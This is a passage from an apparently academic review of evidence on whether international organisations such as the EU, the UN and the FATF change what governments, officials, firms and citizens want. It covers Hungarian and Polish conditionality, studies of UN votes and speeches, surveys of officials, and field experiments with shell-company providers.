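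The payment of 2023 may have weakened the EU's threat. In February 2026, an adviser to the Court of Justice argued in *Parliament v Commission* that the judges should annul the payment. She reasoned that the Commission may not pay until the required reforms are in force and the country is applying them (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24*, 2026).

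Hungarian voters then replaced the government in April 2026, giving Péter Magyar's Tisza party 141 of the 199 seats, enough to amend the constitution. *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026), a chronology from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, reports that the Commission agreed in May to unlock €16.4 billion in return for reforms. It also reports that by July Hungary had passed a constitutional amendment restoring powers to the constitutional court and had joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget and which Orbán had always refused to join. The Commission found in November that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 conditions for its €10 billion share of the EU's recovery fund, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary's €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark*.

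Orbán had faced much the same offer for more than three years, so the money alone cannot explain the sudden change, which came with new people in office. Magyar had less to lose from reform because his power did not depend on the arrangements that the EU wanted Hungary to dismantle. He may also care more about independent courts than Orbán did.

The frozen EU funds may have helped bring Magyar to power. He campaigned on a promise to recover the money, and Hungary's economy had stagnated for years. If voters turned against Orbán partly because he was losing them EU money, the sanction worked through the electorate after failing to move the government. But many voters were also angry about corruption, so it is hard to say how many votes the frozen funds changed.

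The reforms also do not show that the new government would have acted without the money. It submitted its request for the recovery fund on 30 September, the day of the deadline. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*, a Romanian report from September, says that another €2 billion remained blocked over asylum, academic freedom and a child-protection law, and that Hungary had promised to settle these issues by the end of the year. The Court of Justice had ruled in April that the child-protection law, which restricts what minors may see about homosexuality and transgender people, breached the EU's founding values. The government's actions on such issues after most of the money has arrived will be better evidence of its aims than what it did to meet the deadline.

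Poland changed its government earlier, in 2023, but has made less progress. Donald Tusk's coalition passed a bill to let judges choose the judicial council's members again, but President Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS had backed for office, vetoed it in February 2026. The coalition lacks the 60% of votes needed to override him (Free Malaysia Today, *Poland's president vetoes bill restoring courts' independence*, 2026). On 30 November he also vetoed a bill to settle the status of about 3,000 judges appointed through the PiS-era council. Earlier that month, a separate dispute over the constitutional tribunal had led to protests outside the court.

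In the model's terms, Nawrocki is a domestic opponent who can block reform and has little to gain from complying. The EU has also given up much of its leverage. On 20 November, ten days before the second veto, the Commission announced a final recovery payment to Poland of €12.7 billion, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas entrega 10.000 millones a Hungría en único pago al país* (2026). The legal scholars John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele had warned in May that the Commission released Poland's funds too quickly after the 2023 election and should not repeat the mistake in Hungary. But withholding the money probably would not have moved a president who opposes the reforms and could blame Tusk's government for the loss.

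### Whether rewards crowd out conviction

Some economists and psychologists think that rewards can even weaken a conviction that already exists, an effect known as crowding out. In an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, students paid a tiny amount for each correct test answer did worse than unpaid students, although larger payments improved results. In 1999, Edward Deci and colleagues reviewed many experiments and found that people who expected a reward for an interesting task often lost interest in it afterwards.

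Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed in 2003 that rewards can reduce motivation even when people are rational. Someone offered payment for a task may infer that it is unpleasant, or that the person paying doubts it is worth doing for its own sake. Similarly, a candidate for EU membership could reason that the EU would not need to offer billions for independent courts if they were really so good for a country.

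The model of the coastal government shows how crowding out differs from the simple loss of a reward. Suppose a government values a reform at 4, the reform costs 5 to introduce, and the EU offers a reward of 4. The government complies. The reward disappears after accession, but the government keeps the reform because keeping it costs less than introducing it, say 3. If the offer had lowered the government's valuation to 2, the government would still have complied before accession, since 2 plus 4 is more than 5, but it would abandon the reform afterwards, since 2 is less than 3.

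There is little evidence of crowding out in enlargement. The theory predicts that new members will comply less with EU rules after accession, especially those that received the most money, but most have complied fairly well with EU market law. Hungary's democratic decline does not support the theory either, because Eurostat figures suggest that Hungary has received smaller EU transfers than Estonia, both per person and relative to the size of its economy, and Estonia has remained a stable democracy. The two countries started from different positions, so this comparison does not refute the theory.

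The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the offer of membership damaged Hungarian politicians' commitment to democracy. Such damage should have been visible soon after 2004, but it appeared only after Orbán's victory in 2010. In 2026, voters turned out in record numbers and gave a large majority to a party that promised closer ties with the EU. Some of them may only have wanted the money, but the result does not suggest that the rewards had made the public lose its attachment to Europe.

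Crowding out can also occur only where someone already holds a conviction. The Latvian deputies who voted for the quota did not want to make citizenship easier, so the Council of Europe's threat could hardly have weakened their commitment to doing so. The people most at risk were reformers who already favoured minority rights and then had to defend them as a condition of entry. Kelley did not measure their beliefs before and after, and neither did the later studies that counted broken rules. A proper test would also need similar countries that carried out the same reforms without a reward, but the EU offered membership to nearly every country suitable for comparison.

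## Statistical studies of whether members grow alike

One enlargement cannot show whether international bodies change governments in general, so some researchers have compared most of the world's countries over several decades. They reason that if dealings within these bodies change what governments want, members should grow more alike the longer they belong. To test this, they have tried to use a government's votes at the United Nations, its human rights record and its speeches to measure what it wants.

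### Votes in the General Assembly

In *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence*, Bearce and Bondanella (2007) examined whether pairs of countries around the world that belonged to more of the same organisations went on to vote more alike in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions are not binding, so a government should be fairly free to vote for what it wants.

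Their measure starts from the distance between two countries' votes. Suppose a yes and a no are 2 apart, and an abstention is 1 away from either. Two countries vote on ten resolutions. They agree on seven, oppose each other on one, and on the other two one country abstains while the other votes yes. The distances add up to 4, out of a possible 20. The score is

S = 1 − 2 × (total distance ÷ greatest possible distance),

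which here is 0.6. It runs from −1, for countries that always oppose each other, to 1, for countries that always agree. The results look sensible, since the United States scores high with the United Kingdom and low with North Korea.

Bearce and Bondanella found that countries grew more alike if they shared structured organisations, meaning those with extensive permanent institutions. Sharing loosely organised bodies made no difference. The effect was weaker between countries of very unequal power, which is some evidence against coercion. If strong states were just pressing weak ones to vote their way, unequal pairs should have converged most.

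The estimated effect grew with each extra year the two researchers allowed between shared membership and voting, up to four years. They argue that this delay fits socialisation better than an exchange of information, which should work quickly. But governments can also learn slowly. Bondanella's doctoral thesis, *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Determinants of Member State Interest Convergence* (2009), treats new ideas about cause and effect as one source of changed interests, alongside new norms. Her "convergence of interests" could therefore be a convergence of beliefs.

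The thesis also indicates roughly how small the effect is. Bondanella counted the committees, working groups and other units inside each organisation, assuming that more units mean more meetings. Sharing about three more organisations that had at least ten such units raised a pair's score by 0.0018 five years later. Her model lets part of each year's change carry over to the next, so the total effect is larger. Even if two-thirds carried over, though, the total would be about 0.005, compared with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the scores.

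Bondanella expected persuasion to work best between similar governments. Pairs that shared a culture did converge more, but pairs with similar political systems converged less. Her follow-up article, *Intergovernmental Organizations, Interaction, and Member State Interest Convergence* (2015), again broadly supports the idea that more interaction brings more convergence, although some evidence went against one of its three hypotheses about which features of an organisation matter.

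Pressure over aid also affects how some countries vote. Since 1985, American law has required the State Department to identify important votes in the Assembly, and the US aid agency to consider how recipients voted. Carter and Stone (2010), in *Sincere or Strategic?*, found that linking aid to these votes led recipients to vote strategically. If two recipients both start voting with the United States, their votes will become more alike, even if neither has influenced the other. The weaker effect in unequal pairs therefore doesn't rule out pressure from a third country.

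The EU works hard to vote as a bloc. Its members' diplomats meet every morning while the Assembly is in session, according to officials interviewed by Chelotti and colleagues. When Cyprus wanted to abstain on a resolution about Georgia in 2013, other members lobbied it to vote with them. "We keep the pressure up", a German official said. Bondanella deals with blocs by giving each pair of countries its own baseline, so two countries that have always voted together do not affect the estimate. This does not help when a country joins a bloc or a bloc becomes more disciplined, and either may happen just as the countries come to share more organisations.

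The scores can change even when no government has changed its position. Häge and Hug point out in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations* that the scores cover only resolutions that come to a vote. If the seven resolutions on which the two imaginary countries agreed had passed by consensus, only three votes would remain, and their score would fall from 0.6 to −0.33. The usual scores also don't correct for agreement by chance. Two countries that each vote yes 90% of the time, and no otherwise, will agree on 82% of resolutions even if they vote independently.

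Sitting together seems to have little effect on voting. Mosler (2023), in *Seatmate, Votemate*, used random variation in the Assembly's seating plan to compare neighbours with other pairs on 5,334 resolutions since 1952. On average, neighbours were 0.15 percentage points less likely to vote alike, though the pattern differed for strategically important resolutions. Sitting side by side is a much weaker form of contact than serving on a committee for years, so this is not strong evidence against Bearce and Bondanella.

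### Human rights records

A government has much more at stake in how it treats its opponents than in how it votes. In *The Company You Keep* (2010) and a later book, the political scientist Brian Greenhill found that countries' human rights records move towards those of the countries with which they share organisations. It made no difference whether an organisation dealt with human rights. Greenhill concluded that governments were conforming to social pressure, reasoning that persuasion would have had a stronger effect in organisations that deal with human rights.

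Weyrauch and Steinert reply that such organisations can also be expected to exert more pressure over human rights, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. They agree with Greenhill that an organisation's influence depends on who its members are. On this view, the International Organisation of Vine and Wine may be a better influence than the UN Human Rights Council, which has had serious abusers among its members.

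Their own study uses timing instead. It covers 73 organisations from 1965 to 2014, each with at least 50 permanent staff. They selected countries that joined during those years with a worse human rights record than the average member, and measured the gap between each country's score and the other members' average every year. Scores run from −3.1 to 4.7, with higher scores indicating better records, and account for monitoring becoming stricter over time.

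If incentives drive the improvement, the gap should shrink just before entry and widen again after an exit. Weyrauch and Steinert found that it shrank only slightly before entry, then kept shrinking slowly the longer a country stayed. It showed no systematic change after 37 exits. They attribute the small size of the improvement during membership partly to the many other influences on how a state treats its people.

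They also tested whether governments had switched from imprisoning opponents to making them disappear, which is harder to trace. They looked separately at political killings, torture, political imprisonment and disappearances, each on a three-point scale. The longer countries belonged, the more they improved on all four measures, including disappearances.

The ratings in this test come from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department, so an unreported disappearance looks like an improvement. Schmidt (2025), who studies the UN's reviews of countries' human rights records, argues that states respond to monitoring by taking some visible steps while trying to make future violations harder to uncover. If so, some governments may have improved on all four measures partly by getting better at hiding abuses.

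Weyrauch and Steinert conclude only that governments' motives were "at least not exclusively" instrumental. They contrast these with "intrinsic" motives, which include learning how to protect rights, for example by reforming the police. A government can learn this without changing its preferences.

Their design could also show a gradual improvement where an organisation had no influence. Some countries with worse than average records will have joined during an unusually bad period, and their records would tend to recover anyway. Others were becoming democracies, and a new democracy may join several organisations and then spend a decade bringing its police and army under control. The main models adjust for income, civil war and ratification of the UN covenant on civil and political rights, but not for how democratic a country is.

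Weyrauch and Steinert respond to the problem of selection by arguing that organisations form mainly by region, not by shared attitudes to human rights, and they report that their results hold when they adjust for region. This is a reasonable reply to the worry that similar countries join the same organisations. It doesn't address the timing of entry, because a government may decide to join its regional organisation just as it begins to reform.

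If members grow alike, countries that join with a better record than the other members should get worse. If they also improve, the cause is more likely to be a general trend. Weyrauch and Steinert left this test to later research.

When they split the sample, they also found no significant effect of belonging to human rights organisations, only of belonging to other kinds of organisation. This fits their view that the other members matter more than an organisation's purpose. But it is hard to explain by persuasion, because diplomats seem unlikely to persuade each other to stop torture in meetings where the subject seldom comes up.

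The exits are the closest the study comes to removing a reward, but there are few of them and the margin of error is wide. Weyrauch and Steinert argue that the lack of change after an exit is more telling because a government that leaves has probably fallen out with the other members, so its record would be expected to move away from theirs. However, most countries belong to many organisations, so leaving one removes only a little of the pressure to conform. Even a government that had improved purely for its reputation might see no reason to undo the improvement.

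### Speeches at the General Debate

Chelotti and colleagues looked for a measure of preferences that other governments influence less. Every September, each UN member gives a speech of about fifteen minutes at the General Debate on whatever it considers most important. Officials from EU countries, who had described the daily meetings about votes, said nobody coordinates these speeches. A German representative called them "the most sovereign thing that a country does" at the UN.

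The researchers estimated positions from speeches using Wordscores, a method that compares how often different texts use each word.

1. The researchers choose two reference speeches to mark the ends of a scale. One scale runs from Russia's speech, at −1, to the EU's, at 1.
2. The computer scores each word by where it appears. Suppose the EU's speech uses "climate" six times per thousand words and Russia's uses it twice. A reader who came across the word in one of the two speeches would have a 75% chance of being in the EU's, so the word scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. If "NATO" appears once per thousand words in the EU's speech and four times in Russia's, it scores −0.6.
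3. A country's position is the average score of the words in its speech. If these were the only two words that counted, a speech with three mentions of "climate" and one of "NATO" would score 0.225. With one mention of "climate" and three of "NATO", it would score −0.325.

The researchers repeated this for every year from 1971 to 2014, and built another scale running from the American speech to the EU's. They then estimated how far countries moved towards the EU's end when they applied to join, when they became candidates and when they became members. They did this for 162 countries worldwide and again for 41 in Europe, adjusting for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in a given year. The table gives their estimates. The units have no natural meaning, so only the relative sizes matter.

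| Stage | World, Russia–EU scale | World, US–EU scale | Europe, Russia–EU scale | Europe, US–EU scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 0.130 | 0.092 | 0.083 | 0.097 |
| Candidate | 0.104 | 0.081 | 0.108 | 0.178 |
| Member | 0.216 | 0.201 | 0.296 | 0.375 |

All four estimates for membership are statistically significant, and they hold up when the researchers change the model. The estimates for the earlier stages are less reliable. Applying has a significant effect only in the world sample, and candidacy only on the US–EU scale in Europe. Chelotti and colleagues conclude that socialisation explains the pattern better than incentives do, because incentives should have had their strongest effect before entry.

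It is less clear how much of the shift came with entry itself. If a country stops counting as a candidate once it joins, the effect of joining is the difference between the last two rows. On the Russia–EU scale, this difference is 0.112 for the world, slightly less than the 0.130 associated with applying. In Europe it is 0.188, clearly more than the shift at either earlier stage. The European figures therefore support the study's conclusion better than the world figures do.

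Members moved further towards the EU on the Russia–EU scale the longer they belonged, and showed no clear further change on the US–EU scale after joining. They did not drift back on either scale. This result favours socialisation more than Kelley's finding that European bodies seldom changed minority laws by argument alone, but a government risks much less by giving a speech than by changing a citizenship law.

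The ten countries that joined the EU in 2004 moved closer to it in their speeches after joining, although many people had expected them to pull EU foreign policy towards Washington. In 1995 the central and eastern European applicants had supported EU foreign policy declarations only about a quarter of the times the EU invited them to, and in 2003 several backed the United States over Iraq. After joining, they spoke less about security and their own region, and more about climate change, gender equality and development aid. The share of their speeches on topics typical of the EU had trailed that of the six founding members by a fairly constant amount, and the gap closed only after 2004.

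Chelotti and colleagues argue that if shared material interests had caused the change, the new members would have talked more about trade and energy. But the new members may have stopped talking about security because they felt safer. Eight of the ten had joined NATO by the spring of 2004, and a government with a new military alliance has less need to use its fifteen minutes to talk about its neighbours. Most of the former communist applicants had also lacked a budget for development aid, and once they had aid programmes, they had something to report. Governments could make both changes without ranking outcomes differently.

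A more basic limitation is that word counts measure what a government talks about better than what it thinks. Two governments can talk a lot about Georgia and take opposite sides. Chelotti and colleagues got similar results for membership using other measures of similarity that do not depend on the Russian or American speeches, but these measures also compare wording.

Speeches are weak evidence of preferences if leaders don't mean what they say. Kentikelenis and Voeten (2020), in *Legitimacy challenges to the liberal world order*, tested this by comparing what leaders said at the General Debate about debt relief for poor countries with what their officials said in more private settings. Finance ministers and central bankers at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank repeated or expanded on most of the leaders' demands, and countries' representatives on the IMF's board took similar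 positions. The officials differed mainly in using less emotional language. This is good evidence that the speeches are more than posturing, at least on an issue where money is at stake, though Kentikelenis and Voeten accept that leaders sometimes posture for audiences at home.

*Quantifying Foreign Policy Europeanization*, a later study of speeches at the General Debate, uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much new members changed with how much other countries changed over the same years. If a new member's similarity to the EU rises by 15 points while that of non-members rises by 8, the method attributes 7 points to membership. The study finds that countries gradually move towards the EU's positions and norms after several years of membership. A gradual change fits socialisation better than a sudden one would, and the comparison removes shocks that affect all countries equally,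 such as the end of the Cold War. It cannot remove shocks that mainly affect those who join, such as entry into NATO for the countries that joined the EU in 2004.

### Reviews in random order

All these studies of membership share the problem that governments choose when to join. Ma and Schmidt (2026), in the working paper *Adaptation to International Organizations*, found a setting where timing was mostly random. Since 2008 the UN Human Rights Council has reviewed each country's human rights record roughly every four years, in a session where other governments question the country's delegates for three and a half hours. A lottery in 2007 set most of the order. Many of the same diplomats speak at the International Labour Conference, which meets in the same building in Geneva each June, so whether they speak there before or after their country's review is largely random.

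Ma and Schmidt analysed 2,653 speeches at the labour conference. Before a review, 16% of government speeches mentioned human rights. In the two years afterwards, government delegates were about 8 percentage points less likely to mention them, relative to the workers' and employers' delegates who also represent each country. If the review had socialised diplomats, they should have talked about human rights more. Ma and Schmidt call the pattern adaptation, meaning that diplomats pick up the language of a forum they are about to face and drop it afterwards.

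Much of the 8-point difference, however, comes from the workers and employers, who mentioned human rights about 5 points more often after a review. The governments' rate fell by only 2 or 3 points. Reviews may have encouraged trade unions to raise the subject, which would make them a poor comparison group. Even so, the governments did not show the increase that socialisation predicts.

Ma and Schmidt also argue that individual diplomats carry the language from one forum to the other, because the drop was statistically significant only where the two delegations had members in common. This argument is weaker, since the estimated drop in mentions of human rights is nearly the same with shared members (6.9 points) as without them (6.4 points). The second figure probably falls short of significance because it comes from half as many speeches.

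The lottery gives a reason to doubt what the studies of EU membership infer from persistence, though it does not refute them, since a review takes an afternoon and EU diplomats meet for years. If governments adjust their language to their surroundings, an EU member would keep doing so for as long as it belonged, and speeches that stay close to the EU's for ten years could reflect ten years of adaptation.

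Britain's departure from the EU in 2020 offers a way to distinguish adaptation from a more lasting change. Chelotti and colleagues could not use it because their data end in 2014. If British speeches moved away from the EU's soon after the country left, adaptation would be the better explanation. If they stayed close, that would be evidence of a more lasting change, but from only one case, and Britain still has many reasons to agree with its neighbours.

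## Surveys and experiments with officials, firms and citizens

Governments' speeches and votes are public, but researchers have to guess the reasons for them. Surveys let researchers question people directly, usually in confidence. A change in what a government wants has to begin with somebody, most likely people who deal with an international body every day.

### Officials in Brussels

The European Commission expects its officials to serve the EU as a whole, and its staff rules forbid them to take instructions from any government. It also picks most of its own staff. In *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, Hooghe (2005) reasoned that if the Commission could not shape its employees' preferences, hardly any international body could. She gave questionnaires to its most senior permanent officials. In 1996, 105 of 204 replied, and in 2002, 93 of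 230 did.

These officials were more pro-European than other people. On average across thirteen policy areas, 65% of them wanted the EU to take decisions jointly, compared with 56% of national elites and 53% of the public. None described their identity as purely national, whereas 42% of the public did.

To find out whether the Commission had made them this way, Hooghe measured on a seven-point scale how far each official thought that European institutions, rather than the member states, should be the pillars of the EU. She then compared officials with different lengths of service, adjusting for their backgrounds. Each extra year in the Commission was associated with a rise of 0.014 points. At that rate, an official would take 71 years to move one point, from neutral to mildly favourable. The true effect could be zero, and even at the top of the usual margin of error, a one-point rise would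 take about 24 years.

National background mattered much more. With everything else equal, officials from the most federal countries scored about 5.7 and those from the most centralised about 3.8. A German official has grown up with the idea that several levels of government can share authority, so a stronger EU looks familiar. Studying abroad made no clear difference.

The exception was the 78 officials who had joined before they were thirty. Among them, each additional year of service was associated with a rise of 0.077 points, or one point in thirteen years. Hooghe had expected people with little experience to be easier to shape, an idea that also appears in Gheciu's work on NATO's training. But among officials who all joined young, those who have served longest are also the oldest. One older Dutch official told Hooghe that he was "a child of the war" and that his generation would do anything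 to avoid another. The Commission may have shaped the views of these long-serving officials, or they may have arrived in the 1960s and 1970s with stronger convictions than later recruits.

Departures are another problem, because if officials who disliked the Commission's aims left sooner, the long-serving officials who remained would look more committed even if nobody had changed their mind. More than half of the officials Hooghe interviewed in 1996 had left by September 2001. Researchers can address this problem by questioning the same people several times. Later research has contested Hooghe's main conclusion, finding that the Commission does affect its officials' values and that the size of the effect depends partly on their age when they joined.

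Hooghe also looked for self-interest and found that its influence depended on the question. Whether the EU should have more power has little bearing on an official's career, but whether the Commission should promote people on merit, without regard to nationality, matters much more. She describes a Danish director who lost his chance of the top rank when a younger and better-connected Dane took the post reserved for Denmark. In 1996, officials' career interests explained far more of their views on national influence over the Commission than their backgrounds did. On the powers of the EU, backgrounds explained 23% of the differences in their views and interests 9%. The same official may therefore answer one question from conviction and another from self-interest.

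### Officials in Morocco

Commission officials apply for their jobs, and about a quarter of those Hooghe interviewed said they joined partly for the European ideal. Officials in an authoritarian state who work with Europeans on customs or pollution have made no such choice. The EU's Twinning Program brings them together with officials from member states to solve practical problems, and democracy is not on the agenda.

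The political scientist Tina Freyburg asked whether Moroccan officials picked up democratic habits through technical cooperation. She surveyed 150 officials about their attitudes to democratic governance, compared those who had taken part in such cooperation with those who had not, and also conducted interviews. Her findings support the fairly optimistic view that technical cooperation can acquaint officials with democratic decision-making and make them more favourable to it.

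In one respect this is a better test than the enlargement studies, because the EU has not offered Morocco membership, the largest reward. State officials also benefit from the existing regime and have reason to keep it.

Freyburg measured attitudes only once, which weakens the comparison. If ministries send their most open-minded staff to work with Europeans, participants would have differed from their colleagues from the start. An official may also have gained a new belief rather than a new preference, for example by learning from a Danish or Spanish colleague that consulting the public produces regulations that work better.

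A small sample limits what researchers can conclude from finding no effect. In survey data on Moroccan officials, those who had studied in democracies did not have significantly more democratic attitudes. But a survey of 150 people, split evenly into two groups, can reliably detect only differences of almost half a standard deviation or more, which is large for an attitude.

### Messages to firms that sell companies

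Random assignment keeps differences in who takes part from biasing the comparison. If researchers randomly choose which firms receive which message, the groups should be alike in everything else, including traits nobody can measure. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman used this method to study firms that set up companies for clients.

Some of these clients want shell companies, which do no real business but can own property and hold bank accounts. If nobody can trace the owner, a shell company is useful for hiding bribes. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which publishes lists of uncooperative countries, therefore requires the firms that set up these companies to establish who their customers are. The three researchers posed as consultants who wanted a company and confidentiality. The firms did not know they were being studied, so their replies are evidence of how they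 act in private.

For an early version of the experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman wrote to 1,264 firms in 182 countries, with messages based on theories of international relations. One message mentioned the international standard, which should help if firms break rules out of ignorance, as the managerial school believes. Another mentioned penalties, as a rationalist would advise. A third expressed a wish to do the proper thing by following the standard, which should appeal to a firm that has accepted the norm.

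Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Brief 14* describes the full project, which sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms. The project added emails from customers who offered to pay extra for confidentiality and from customers whose profiles suggested corruption or terrorism. The table gives the results outside the United States. Firms complied fully if they asked for notarised photo identification. The "placebo" message came from a citizen of a small, rich country with little corruption and mentioned no rules.

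| Message | Emails | Full compliance | Partial compliance | Non-compliance | Refusal | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 1,118 | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| International standard | 391 | 16.9% | 16.4% | 9.0% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Penalties | 383 | 15.9% | 19.3% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Extra payment | 381 | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
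| Terrorism risk | 425 | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

None of the theories is well supported. Telling firms about the standard had no significant effect, so ignorance of the rule was probably not the main reason for breaking it. Mentioning penalties did not raise compliance either. Compliance fell from 18.9% to 15.9%, a drop small enough to be due to chance, although the three researchers' book *Global Shell Games* concludes that threats of penalties can backfire. According to the brief, compliance also fell when the message appealed to norms.

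*Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (2015) reports that offering firms extra payment reduced compliance. But the share of firms willing to sell an untraceable company also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%. The main increase was in the share that did not reply. Many firms may have decided that a stranger offering extra money for secrecy was too risky to deal with.

The same difficulty affects the other messages. All of them came from a would-be customer, who cannot punish a firm for breaking the rules and has no standing to teach it what is right. A customer who brings up penalties may just sound suspicious. The experiment is therefore reliable evidence of how firms respond to such remarks from customers, but poor evidence of how they would respond to the same words from a regulator.

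The experiment is even further from a test of socialisation, because an appeal to norms in an email can at most remind a firm of a standard it already accepts. A firm that had internalised the standard would ask for identification without a reminder, but fewer than one in five firms in the placebo group complied fully. The FATF had therefore not yet led most of these firms to follow its rule for its own sake.

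American firms complied less often, and only three of the 829 that received the placebo complied fully. When the message said that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, enforced the disclosure rules, the share offering a company without proper identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Full compliance stayed at 0.4%, and more firms stopped replying. Mentioning the FATF made little difference. Firms seem to worry more about a tax agency that can audit them than about an international body, at least enough to avoid a customer who might cause trouble.

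### Where firms obeyed

Compliance varied more between places than between messages. Getting an untraceable company was about three times as hard in tax havens as in rich countries. Firms in poor countries also often complied better than firms in rich ones, so the cost of checking passports cannot be what prevents compliance.

In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) analysed 2,161 requests to 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Mentioning the standard, penalties or norms had few effects across the whole sample, but firms in tax havens did respond to messages about international law. The researchers had planned this comparison before collecting the data, so they did not find it by searching through subgroups.

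International pressure is a plausible reason for the difference. In the 2000s rich governments and international organisations pressed tax havens hard to tighten their laws, while putting little pressure on rich countries. Governments that feared blacklisting had reason to audit their firms, and the firms then had reason to take a mention of the rules seriously. International bodies would then have led firms to ask for identification by changing their incentives. But countries do not become tax havens at random, and havens differ from other countries in many ways. Firms there depend on foreign clients, for example, and may care more about their reputation.

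A country's formal laws did not predict firms' conduct well. The FATF graded countries on whether their authorities could find out who owns a company. Allred and colleagues found that these grades explained less than 4% of the variation in firms' compliance, and that the FATF's grades on two related rules explained almost none.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade in which many countries introduced stricter rules. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report that compliance had apparently not improved and may have declined. The result is preliminary, but it looks like decoupling between governments' laws and firms' practice on a very large scale.

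A related experiment suggests that banks' decisions have little to do with either norms or incentives. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up twelve real companies and used them to request accounts from about 12,000 banks and other financial firms. Under FATF rules, banks should be more careful with riskier customers. An early version of the study, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), reports that risk made almost no difference to whether a bank offered an account. Customers who claimed a turnover of $30 million were also treated much the same as those who claimed $500,000.

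The researchers attribute this to organisational scripts, or standard routines for classifying and handling requests. An employee who follows a checklist doesn't weigh the bank's profit or the harm of money laundering. Scholars whom the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected banks to respond to risk. It is therefore hard to infer a firm's preferences from its behaviour, since a bank may ask for documents because someone once put the question on a form. The finding also suggests that an international body might achieve more by revising the form than by trying to persuade bank staff.

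### Citizens and endorsements

International bodies can also influence governments through voters. If people come to support a policy because the United Nations recommends it, their government may find it easier to adopt. Several American survey experiments have found that mentioning international law or norms moves opinion towards compliance by 4 to 20 percentage points.

*How can international organizations shape public opinion?* (Greenhill, 2020) reports two survey experiments that tested how endorsements affect Americans' views. One concerned REDD+, a scheme to reduce deforestation, and the other the resettlement of Syrian refugees. Endorsement by the UN had a larger effect than endorsement by organisations known for technical expertise or by prominent campaign groups. Greenhill found this somewhat surprising. If people used endorsements mainly to learn whether a policy would work, those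 from the expert organisations should have had the largest effect.

But people may not know which organisations are expert. Most Americans have heard of the UN but may learn nothing from the views of a technical body they do not know, so the result does not rule out learning. It does suggest that an organisation's public standing matters more than its competence.

Anjum, Chilton and Usman ran a similar experiment in Pakistan on four policies to improve women's rights. They told a randomly chosen group of respondents that the UN had proposed the policies. This group supported the policies more and was more willing to act to help bring them about. In OpenGlobalRights' *Using experiments to improve women's rights in Pakistan*, the researchers call the increase substantial but add that it was concentrated among people who had confidence in the UN. Hearing that the UN had proposed the policies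 had no effect on people without that confidence. All the respondents were educated city residents, and women's rights may be unusual among the subjects on which the UN gives advice.

The role of confidence has two possible explanations. Someone who trusts the UN's judgement may infer that the policies will do good, which is a change in belief. Someone who identifies with the international community may want Pakistan to meet its standards, which is closer to social influence. In both cases, the respondent supports the policies without coming to care more about women's lives. The experiment measured support for policies, so it detected a change in policy preference.

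An organisation may be less persuasive when it speaks about itself. *Legitimacy Politics* (2023), by Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg, includes a survey experiment in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States on five organisations, including the EU and the International Monetary Fund. Messages from member governments and campaign groups changed people's views of an organisation's legitimacy more than its own messages did. This is consistent with Greenhill's result, because he asked about forests and refugees, on which the UN is an outside adviser, whereas an organisation that praises itself has an obvious interest in the answer.

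### From one answer to a policy

Random assignment shows what caused a difference, within the limits of chance. If respondents in Pakistan who heard about the UN were more supportive than those who did not, the information was the reason. The studies of votes, speeches and length of service cannot establish cause as cleanly.

A survey experiment typically measures opinions minutes after people have read the message, so it can't show how long the effect lasts. Even Kelman's powerful speaker would have had some influence at that point. To find out whether the effect persists, researchers have to go back to the same people later. A 2025 study by Koru and Mutz followed a panel of citizens over several years, which the introduction to a recent special issue, *Public opinion and international organizations*, describes as rare.

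An effect on individuals may also disappear before it reaches policy, as Kelley acknowledged for Estonia's parliament. *Behavioral Institutionalism*, by Findley and colleagues, calls this the aggregation problem. People in organisations act jointly and under rules, so a change in each person's views need not change what the organisation does. Findley and colleagues' own experiments avoid the problem by treating the firm as the subject, so a reply offering an untraceable company counts as the firm's conduct, whoever wrote it. But such a reply is weak evidence of what anyone at the firm wants.

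A lottery among officials could combine the strengths of these methods. International bodies run many training programmes, and some must have more applicants than places. If an organisation drew the participants by lot, researchers could question both groups before the programme, just after it, and again two years later, when the travel and the contacts had ended. They could also check which drafts and decisions each official had worked on in the meantime. To separate beliefs from preferences, they could ask officials to assume certain facts, for example whether they would keep a rule on public consultation if it made decisions slower and no better. Participants who had only learned that consultation works should then drop the rule as readily as officials who had not taken part.

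## Voluntary programmes for companies in other industries

The firms that sold shell companies had never promised to follow the international standard. Many companies in other industries have made public promises to a UN programme or a trade association, and researchers have compared their later conduct with that of companies that made no such promises.

Companies differ from states in ways that affect whether they keep a promise. If a company spends money on cleaner production, its competitors can undercut it. Its investors can sell their shares or replace its managers, and its staff can leave much more easily than citizens can change country. Ruggie (2002), in *The Theory and Practice of Learning Networks*, notes that some firms cannot motivate the best people with money alone. Companies must also obey national law, whereas states have no authority above them. The law may already require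 what a company promises, or the company may make the promise to prevent a new law. Ruggie told businesses that effective voluntary action would reduce the pressure for less friendly measures.

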